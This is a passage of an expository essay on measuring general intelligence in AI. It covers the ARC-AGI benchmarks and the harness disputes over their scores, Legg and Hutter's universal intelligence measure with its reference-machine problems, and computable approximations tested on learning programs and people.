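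Test         B . . . R   →   ?
```

The first example fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but in the second, red moves only one cell. "Put red in the cell to the left of blue" fits both examples and could be written as a very short program. That rule fails on the test because blue is at the left edge. "Move red towards blue until they touch" also fits both examples and gives the right answer, B R . . .

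In the formula, t corresponds to the left-of-blue rule and s to the towards-blue rule. A system that always picks the shortest rule consistent with the examples may therefore get this puzzle wrong. Most people would probably never consider the left-of-blue rule, because core knowledge leads them to see one object travelling until it bumps into another, which makes the right rule obvious.

### The first two versions

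ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019 with 1,000 puzzles, nearly all made by hand, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that neither AI systems nor their developers could see them in advance. The original evidence on human performance came from only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a later study, H-ARC, that tested members of the public on all 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set.

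Scores rose slowly at first, then very fast. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition result was 53.5%, from systems that kept training during the test. That December OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on a new set of similar puzzles. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) objects that o3 used vastly more computing power than the earlier entries, and that results on ARC were already known to improve with more search. It also reports that competitors had run about 10,000 evaluations over four years. Each evaluation returns a score, and developers keep the changes that raise it, so information about the hidden puzzles gradually leaks.

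ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning or several rules in succession. More than 400 untrained people tested the puzzles. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with about 30 for the first version. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, now believes that developers' training has compromised both versions, whether or not they intended it. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this can happen without anyone seeing a private puzzle. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, has it solve them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. As evidence, the foundation cites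 a run in which Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much of the score came from them.

It also raises a problem with Chollet's attempt to hold prior knowledge constant. His 2019 paper says that nobody should use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and a language model trained on much of the internet plainly has more.

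### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier technical report, describes the change as a move from static to interactive reasoning, and says every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo and the ability to click a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

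Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019: let the test-taker interact with a task, and score it by how much feedback it needs. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which brings it closer than its predecessors to the experience term in his formula. If people need h actions for a level and the system needs a, the level score is

(h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15

A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score, and the game score cannot exceed the share for the levels completed. A system can therefore score low even if it completes every level. One that wins all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%.

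The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, to make training on look-alikes less effective. The foundation also checked that the games differ from each other. It counts two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This is a practical use of program length, but the check is easy to pass. Two games whose solutions take 100 lines each and share 90 of them would pass, because one program for both needs about 110 lines, which is only 45% fewer than 200.

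To find games that people could play, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidates at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, which qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline h is the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level, using the slower of the two middle players when an even number completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%.

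This selection is the reverse of the one used for Humanity's Last Exam, and it makes people look better at games in general than they are.

The foundation tests commercial models on 55 games, called the semi-private set. At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on this set. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% in a different harness.

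### Two scores on one day

A language model has no memory between calls except what the harness sends back to it, so in a game of hundreds of moves, the harness determines how much the model can learn from its own play.

The foundation wanted its official results to reflect the models alone, so it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It reasoned that a future AGI would not need help designed for a particular task. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and tested these on the others. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% in another game. The foundation concluded that the gains came from human ingenuity and did not carry over to unfamiliar games.

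It also inferred that models could perceive the grids well enough. That does not quite follow, because this harness let the model run code on its record of the game, so the model may not have had to read the grids directly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception rather than planning determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. If so, part of the early gap between people and models had little to do with learning new skills.

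In July, OpenAI objected to how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 frames fill that space. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. It already used both methods in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

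By the time Astra came out, the foundation was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
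|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from how the adapter handles the game's history.

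Both numbers are legitimate. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, while the adapter is closer to how people use Astra and to the conditions of the human tests. Human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The adapter also relies on general features of OpenAI's service, not the sort of game-specific help the foundation had warned about. I would therefore take 99.9% as the better estimate of what Astra can do in these games.

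On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Press reports wrongly compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored on a different harness. TNW admits it made this mistake in its own launch coverage.

### What a perfect score would show

OpenAI's launch page says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. The two statements are compatible, because a system can saturate a test and still lack abilities the test doesn't measure.

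On this test, Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures understate its lead over a typical person, because the baseline counts only people who completed the level. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, failure on a single kind of game that people learn easily is enough to refute a claim of AGI, while success on 55 games removes only one objection to it. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better suited to refuting such claims than to supporting them. Even a low score can mislead, however. Sol's 7.8% did not prove that it could hardly learn new games, because the score partly reflected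 how much the harness made it forget.

A perfect score also leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because the test counts the actions a system takes in a new game but not what it learned beforehand. A model that had practised on a million synthetic games would get the same score for the same play as a model that had never seen one, although the second would be far more intelligent by his definition. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. The private games reduce this problem but do not remove it. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning author in the foundation's open competition found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the official ranking, which suggests that the private games do differ from the public ones.

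It is also unclear how well success in the games predicts success elsewhere. Chollet speculated in 2019 that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He warned that this might prove entirely wrong and that nobody had established the test's validity. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

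None of this would help with a claim of superintelligence, because the scale stops close to the human baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model according to thezvi's *AI #197*, could improve on its predecessor's best score by only a tenth of a point, however capable it is. The foundation could extend the scale a little by comparing systems with its estimates of the fewest actions each game requires. But those estimates assume a player who already knows the rules, and a game that people can finish in eight minutes leaves limited room to outplay them.

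For the next generation of tests, the foundation is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Members of the public do not find either easy, so the foundation would have to give up Chollet's principle of choosing puzzles that people find easy, or use a different group of people as the baseline.

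## Universal intelligence: one score over all computable environments

Chollet keeps people as the reference because somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter had proposed including every task that a computer program can produce, and weighting each by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They call the resulting score *universal intelligence*.

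Legg and Hutter still started from human ideas of intelligence. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula defines each part of that sentence mathematically.

### From a sentence to a formula

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. An *environment* is whatever responds to the actions. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. A tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, so the test uses rewards, much as researchers reward a rat for doing the right thing because they can't explain the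 task to it.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. The agent starts at the bottom and can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides back down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k). An agent that considers only the next reward does poorly here because it always rests, which earns 1/16 in total, while an agent that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3.

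V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. No environment may give more than 1 in total reward. Without this limit, the tester would have to decide how to weigh early success against later success. For example, one agent might earn 0.9 per cycle almost from the start, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second overtakes it after 640. The tester could discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate would give them too little weight in some tasks. With the limit, the way each environment spreads its rewards over time determines how much speed matters.

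The "wide range of environments" is every environment that a program can simulate. These may involve chance, if a program can compute the probabilities. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight.

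Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that Raven's matrices also test. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do better on average under this weighting.

The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its expected rewards:

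Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) lies between 0 and 1.

The measure does not rely on people to select tasks, weight them or score the results. It includes every computable task, uses program length to set their weights, and takes its scores from rewards that the environment generates. A person has to choose only the reference machine used to measure program length.

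Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low because it can only play chess, which has little weight in the score because its rules take a fairly long program to specify. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue. They are less sure how people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

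### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier, gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same sum that Υ measures. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)), adjusts the weights according to how well each environment predicted that experience, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score follows from the definition and is not separate evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

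No computer can run AIXI, since that would require computing K for every environment, but ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to its score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. In that version, a program could store AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table and take any actions afterwards. With k large enough, the remaining rewards would hardly affect the score.

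Legg and Hutter would call the giant look-up table from the old objection to the Turing test intelligent, because they judge an agent by how well it performs, not by how it does so. They also do not adjust the score for the resources an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Under Chollet's definition, by contrast, a system scores lower for knowledge that its developer built in.

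### Two agents in three environments

To see how the sum works, suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Agent A does well in the simplest and poorly in the others, while agent B does fairly well in the simplest and very well in the others.

| K | Weight | A earns | B earns | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1125 | 0.0750 |
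| 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.0281 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Total | | | | 0.119 | 0.107 |

A wins, although B does far better in two of the three environments. If we measure program length on a different reference machine, where the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 3, B leads by 0.135 to 0.054, even though both agents behave as before.

The invariance theorem does not rule this out. K is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of c bits between two machines can multiply or divide a weight by 2^c. In the example, two bits were enough to reverse the ranking. An interpreter for one machine on another might take 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, so a weight could change by a factor of up to 2^1000, a 302-digit number.

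### How much the reference machine can distort

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed how to build a reference machine that favours any chosen environment. The machine runs the favoured environment when given the one-bit program "1". If a program begins with, say, ten 0s, the machine strips them off and runs the rest as an ordinary reference machine would. It never halts on any other program. The favoured environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 2^(−10), or about 0.001.

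If the favoured environment is chess and Deep Blue earns 0.9 there, it scores at least 0.45. An agent that earns 0.8 at chess can't score more than 0.401, even if it is perfect in every other environment. The new machine is still universal, and the definition of Υ allows it.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of reference machine can give even AIXI a score near zero. In one of their environments, the reward depends only on the agent's first action. One action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and every other action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. If the action that leads to hell is the one that an AIXI built on a different machine takes first, that AIXI will score at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with another action will score at least 0.999.

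Another construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy, even doing nothing. For that policy, the machine gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing, but never rewards it again once it does anything else. If AIXI considers this environment ten times as likely as the usual mixture, acting carries a 10/11 chance of earning nothing ever again, so AIXI can expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from acting. If it expects more than that from doing nothing, say 0.2, it will do nothing. Experience won't correct this, because the two possibilities look identical to an agent that never acts. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

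As a result, an AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score close to the minimum when the tester uses an ordinary machine. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum if the tester uses a dogmatic machine that favours its policy.

No ranking holds on every machine, because any two agents whose rewards ever differ can come out in either order. Leike and Hutter prove that if one agent does better than a second in some computable environment, it does worse in another. Their proof constructs an environment that rewards the second agent forever once the two agents choose differently. With Hibbard's method, a tester can give that environment nearly all the weight and put the second agent ahead.

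### Can anyone choose the machine fairly?

One can object that these machines are contrived and that no honest tester would use them. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine can change the ranking, but they expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines are unnatural, but it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural.

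Requiring that an ordinary machine and the proposed one can each simulate the other with a short interpreter may still allow dogmatic machines, and it means choosing the ordinary machine first. A dogmatic machine can run ordinary programs with only about −log₂ ε extra bits, where ε is the expected reward below which AIXI would abandon the favoured policy. For ε = 0.001, that is about ten bits. An interpreter that simulates the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one has to describe the ordinary machine and the favoured policy, but a policy such as doing nothing takes very few bits to describe.

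Hibbard suggests using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. This would give more weight to environments that resemble the real world. That is sensible for testing systems that have to work there, but it brings human judgement back into the measure. Hibbard accepts this, saying that our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in the physical world.

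Another idea is to average over universal machines instead of picking one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find suitable weights for the average. He considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, favoring machines that the current one can simulate with a short program. If the process settled down, the share of time spent at each machine could serve as its weight. Müller proved that the process has no stable distribution, so this method yields no weights.

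*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) avoids program lengths by treating each environment as a voter in an election between two agents. In the example above, B would win by two votes to one on either machine. But there are infinitely many environments, so there is no ordinary majority. An ultrafilter provides a rule for which sets of voters win. There are many ultrafilters, so the tester still has to choose one.

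Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. Υ is also relative, so a score means little unless the reader knows which machine was used. A tester can still state the machine in advance, check whether a ranking holds on several others, and argue that these machines suit the purpose. This supports a claim about general intelligence much more weakly than an absolute scale would, but it is better than leaving the weights unstated, as most benchmarks do.

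### Ranking agents by the hardest level they master

Even with an agreed machine, success in complex environments adds very little to Υ. In the example, B's lead of 0.8 in the third environment adds only 0.003 to its score, while A's lead of 0.3 in the first adds twelve times as much to A's. Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that this is not how we judge people. For any margin, however small, a finite set of environments determines Υ to within that margin. Two systems that have both mastered the simpler environments could therefore have almost identical scores, even if one is far better at hard problems.

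Legg and Hutter would answer that a complex environment can be easy, for example if its observations are very complicated but it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity because they want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses. Hibbard replies that short programs deserve preference as answers, but the environments in the formula are questions, and longer programs are generally harder questions. Υ estimates how much reward an agent would collect in an environment drawn at random with these weights, whereas Hibbard wants to know how hard a problem the agent can handle, which is mostly what a claim of superintelligence is about.

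Hibbard also complains that Υ counts rewards from the first cycle and so gives the agent no time to learn. His alternative is a guessing game between a *predictor*, which is the agent, and an *evader*, which is the environment. In each round, both produce a 0 or a 1. The predictor wins if the two match, and otherwise the evader wins. The predictor masters an evader if it wins every round from some point on.

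He sorts the evaders into levels by memory size. Level m contains every evader with at most m internal states. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it masters every evader. Level 1 has only four evaders. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the predictor's previous guess, and one plays the opposite of that guess.

Suppose a predictor lists the four in that order, follows the first one on the list, and crosses out any evader that would have played differently from what it sees. Both sides start as if the previous guess had been 0. Against the evader that plays opposites, the game goes like this:

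| Round | Guess | Evader plays | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | always 1, opposite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | always 1, opposite |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | opposite |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | opposite |

The predictor never makes another mistake. It masters the other three evaders at least as quickly, so it masters level 1 within three rounds. It fails at level 2 because its list doesn't include an evader that alternates between 0 and 1. Hibbard would record its intelligence as (1, 3), where the second number ranks agents on the same level by how fast they learn.

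The scale has no upper limit, because the same method works on any level if the predictor has enough memory for the list. But no finite predictor can master every level, because a large enough evader can simulate the predictor and play the opposite of its next guess. An agent that fails against a single evader in level 2 can't score above 1, however many harder evaders it masters.

The method needs a lot of memory, however. If machines that differ only in how their states are labelled are counted separately, there are 512 evaders with two states, 139,968 with three, and about 10^27 with ten. Hibbard accepts that computing resources are an important part of what he measures. His standard is also so strict that a predictor that was right 99.99% of the time but never stopped making mistakes would score zero. He suggests relaxing it so that a predictor passes if the proportion of rounds it gets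 right reaches some fixed level above one half.

Another version of the hierarchy sets its levels by how much computing time an evader may use as the game goes on. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) argues that this version combines two separate ideas. The first is to measure an agent by how fast the running times of the evaders it defeats can grow. The second is a specific way of comparing growth rates, which the paper considers somewhat arbitrary. It surveys other ways, which lead to different versions of the measure. The hierarchy needs no weights for individual environments, but someone still has to choose the order of its levels.

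### A version that a computer can run

Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left the test for later. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built one and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They got around the problem of computing K by choosing programs at random. Coin flips determine the bits of each program, as in the definition of algorithmic probability, so short programs appear more often and already have the right weight. The agent's score is then a plain average of its rewards:

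AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ (reward of π in the environment that program pᵢ produces), for i = 1 to N

This differs slightly from the original formula, because every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, not just the shortest. But it avoids having to compute complexities. An earlier test that did compute them had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

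Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine. The symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read an input, write an output, and begin or end a loop. Any string of symbols could serve as a program, which made random sampling easy. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance.

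In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. For example, the program `,.` reads an action and writes it out as the reward, so the agent only has to discover which action has the highest number. Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible once the programs reached about 30 symbols.

Some programs never halt, so the test allows 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discards any program that exceeds the limit. About 90% of programs stayed within it. The test also runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. The comparison between agents used a fixed number of cycles for each agent instead of a limit on total reward.

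Legg and Veness tested six agents, here in order from the lowest score to the highest with 100,000 cycles per environment:

1. Random chooses its actions by chance.
2. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0) learns how valuable each action is after each observation.
4. Q(λ) does the same but also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward.
5. HLQ(λ) is similar to Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
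6. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI, learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures.

They used 10,000 sampled programs for each agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. The agents' scores fell in the expected order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning consistently raised its score, as one would want from a measure of intelligence.

On shorter runs, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, probably because its complex model takes longer to learn, while the other five agents kept their order. The ranking therefore depends on how many cycles the tester allows, a choice that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid by limiting the total reward. Legg and Veness also tuned most of the agents on the test itself, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be otherwise.

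The results give little evidence of how much the reference machine matters in practice. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or the order of the reward and the observation, left the results much the same, but these are small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness admit that they have "only one data point", though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried. A stronger test would check whether the agents ranked in the same order across several very different languages.

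The ranking is also easier to interpret for these agents than it would be for modern AI systems, because researchers already knew that Q(λ) was a more capable learner than Freq and could check whether the test ranked them correctly. If two language models came out in a surprising order, nobody would know whether the order reflected their abilities or a flaw in the test. Testing a language model would also take a lot of computation, because with 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles for each, it would have to choose a billion actions.

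No people took the test, so its scores can't show that any agent is superhuman. Legg and Veness mention a related trial with simpler environments, in which people did no better than a basic Q-learning program. They suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than people.

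## A universal test tried on people and a learning program

The trial that Legg and Veness mention was part of anYnt, a Spanish-funded project that ran from 2009 to 2011. The project's web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, gives its ultimate goal as a practical way to measure the intelligence of higher animals, people and machines on a universal scale. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) supplied the theory in *Measuring universal intelligence*. They wanted a test that would suit any agent, however clever or slow, and that a tester could stop at any time. They called it an *anytime* test because it would give a rough score if stopped early and a better estimate the longer it ran.

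### From the formula to an anytime test

Drawing environments at random with Legg and Hutter's weights would not work, because the same trivial ones would keep coming up. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that about 16 environments, those with complexities of up to four bits, would have roughly 95% of the weight. A complex environment can also be easy in practice. For example, one might be trivial unless the agent begins with a particular sequence of 20 left or right moves. There are about a million such sequences, so hardly any agent would reach the difficult part.

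The test therefore uses only *reward-sensitive* environments, in which the agent always has two possible courses of action, each at most n steps long, that lead to different total rewards. This rules out the "heaven" and "hell" environments of the last section. Mistakes may still be permanent. For example, a door may lock behind the agent, as long as its actions still affect its rewards in the next room. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where they lose whatever they do, though a tester could fix this by giving points for losing later.

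Environments must also be *balanced*. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and a random agent must average zero in the long run. If rewards are always positive, as in Legg and Hutter's version, an agent can raise its total just by acting more often. With balanced rewards, the tester can use the average reward per action, and an average reliably above zero shows that the agent has learned something.

To get a complexity that a computer can calculate, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add a penalty for slowness to program length:

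complexity of μ = min { |p| + log(longest response time of p in the first n steps) }, over all programs p that produce μ

With base-2 logarithms, an environment program that takes up to 1,024 computation steps to respond counts as ten bits longer than a program of the same length that takes one step. Counting steps this way also keeps the agent from waiting hours for a reply.

The test then adapts to the agent. It starts with a complexity level ξ of 1 and a time limit τ of one microsecond, and repeats three steps:

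1. Pick an unused environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ.
2. Let the agent act in it for time τ, and record its average reward r.
3. Multiply ξ by 1 + r/2, and multiply τ by 1.5.

The score is the average of r over all the environments used. The next environment is more complex after a good result and simpler after a bad one. An agent that failed on purpose to get easier environments would receive negative rewards, which count towards its score. Adaptive tests for people work in a similar way, but this test bases difficulty on the environment's program, so it does not need earlier test-takers.

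If a person needs four seconds for each move, the first 38 environments would be over in about ten seconds, before the person could move in any of them. A 20-minute test would reach about 50 environments, so roughly three quarters of the results averaged would be zeros. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to affect the score, and its effect shrinks the longer the test runs. They also offer a version that limits the number of steps instead of the time.

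A more serious problem is that the score leaves out ξ, the level the agent has reached. In an adaptive test, strong and weak candidates may have similar success rates because the strong ones get harder questions. Tests for people allow for this by factoring in question difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect better agents to keep earning more because very complex environments contain many simple patterns to exploit, but this is a hypothesis. If it is wrong, two agents of very different ability could get nearly the same score.

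### Good, Evil and twenty people

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested a simplified prototype of a universal test on people and a learning program. The prototype did not adapt to the player and gave each player the same number of steps.

Each exercise takes place on a set of cells with one-way connections between them. At every step the player chooses an action, which leads to another cell or leaves the player in place. Two other figures, Good and Evil, move at the same time. Both repeat the same fixed sequence of moves but start from different cells. The player gains a reward for landing on Good's cell and loses one for landing on Evil's.

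In a made-up example, three cells, A, B and C, form a ring, and the rewards are 1 and −1. Good and Evil alternate between moving one cell forward and staying put. Good starts at A and Evil at C. The player starts at A and always heads for the cell where Good has just been.

| Step | Good | Evil | Player | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A | −1 |
| 2 | B | A | B | +1 |
| 3 | C | B | B | −1 |
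| 4 | C | B | C | +1 |

A player who chases Good earns zero on average, no better than moving at random. A player who works out the pattern can move with Good and earn 1 at every step.

The test had seven exercises, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. Players had 20 steps in the first exercise and ten more for each extra cell, for a total of 350. The pattern was three moves long on average in the first exercise and nine in the last. Players could see all the cells and figures but had to discover which figure was Good.

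The 20 people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so nothing like a skull and crossbones identified Evil. The program used *Q-learning*, like Legg and Veness's Q(0), and kept its estimates in a table. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose its learning rate and the weight it gave to future rewards by trying 400 combinations. They ran each combination for 1,000 sessions on random environments, with episodes of 10,000 steps, whereas the people had only the task instructions.

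The researchers generated 20 versions of the test and gave each version to one person and to the program:

| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.444 | −0.257 |

The difference of 0.022 between people and the program was not statistically significant (F(1,19) = 0.461, p = 0.506). The F value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 in the program's favour to about 0.05 in people's favour, which doesn't prove that the two were equal but makes a large human advantage on this test unlikely. The number of cells had no significant effect on scores (p = 0.877) or on the gap between people and the program (p = 0.656).

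The pattern of moves affected rewards more than the number of cells did. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves with a standard file compressor. Both people and the program earned less when the compressed sequence was longer. Complexity explained about 20% of the variation in the program's rewards and 7% in people's. The researchers suggest that the link was weaker for people because nobody can reset a person's memory between exercises. People also differ from each other, whereas the same program took all 20 tests.

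### Why people did not come out ahead

The researchers had expected a clear difference between the scores of people and Q-learning. Insa Cabrera (2011) says in his master's thesis on the prototype, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, that one purpose of the trial was to check whether the scores matched the real difference in intelligence. Since Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, they concluded that the test was not general enough. Their conclusion assumes that we already know how far ahead people are, and this assumption matters for validating any such measure.

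A year later, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) reported that the test had given sensible results when used on programs alone. Q-learning earned less in more complex environments, as the theory predicts, and its results differed from a random agent's, as they should. The test therefore seemed to work for programs, but it failed to put people and programs on the same scale.

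One explanation is that the environments were too simple. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and there was no noise. The three figures could occupy only 18 arrangements on three cells and 648 on nine, so a table could cover them all. But the exercises were not too easy for people. They averaged 0.237 on a scale that goes up to 1, and found some of the patterns in the most complex exercises very difficult. Longer patterns might not have helped them, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that more steps would have helped Q-learning more than people, because it needs many interactions to learn.

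More plausibly, the environments were simple in ways that kept people from using their strengths. Each exercise was independent, so people could not build on what they had learned in earlier ones. The researchers also drew each move in a pattern at random, so 222222222 was no more likely than 201210200, although a person would learn the first far more easily. This supports Legg and Veness's suspicion that random patterns suited the algorithm.

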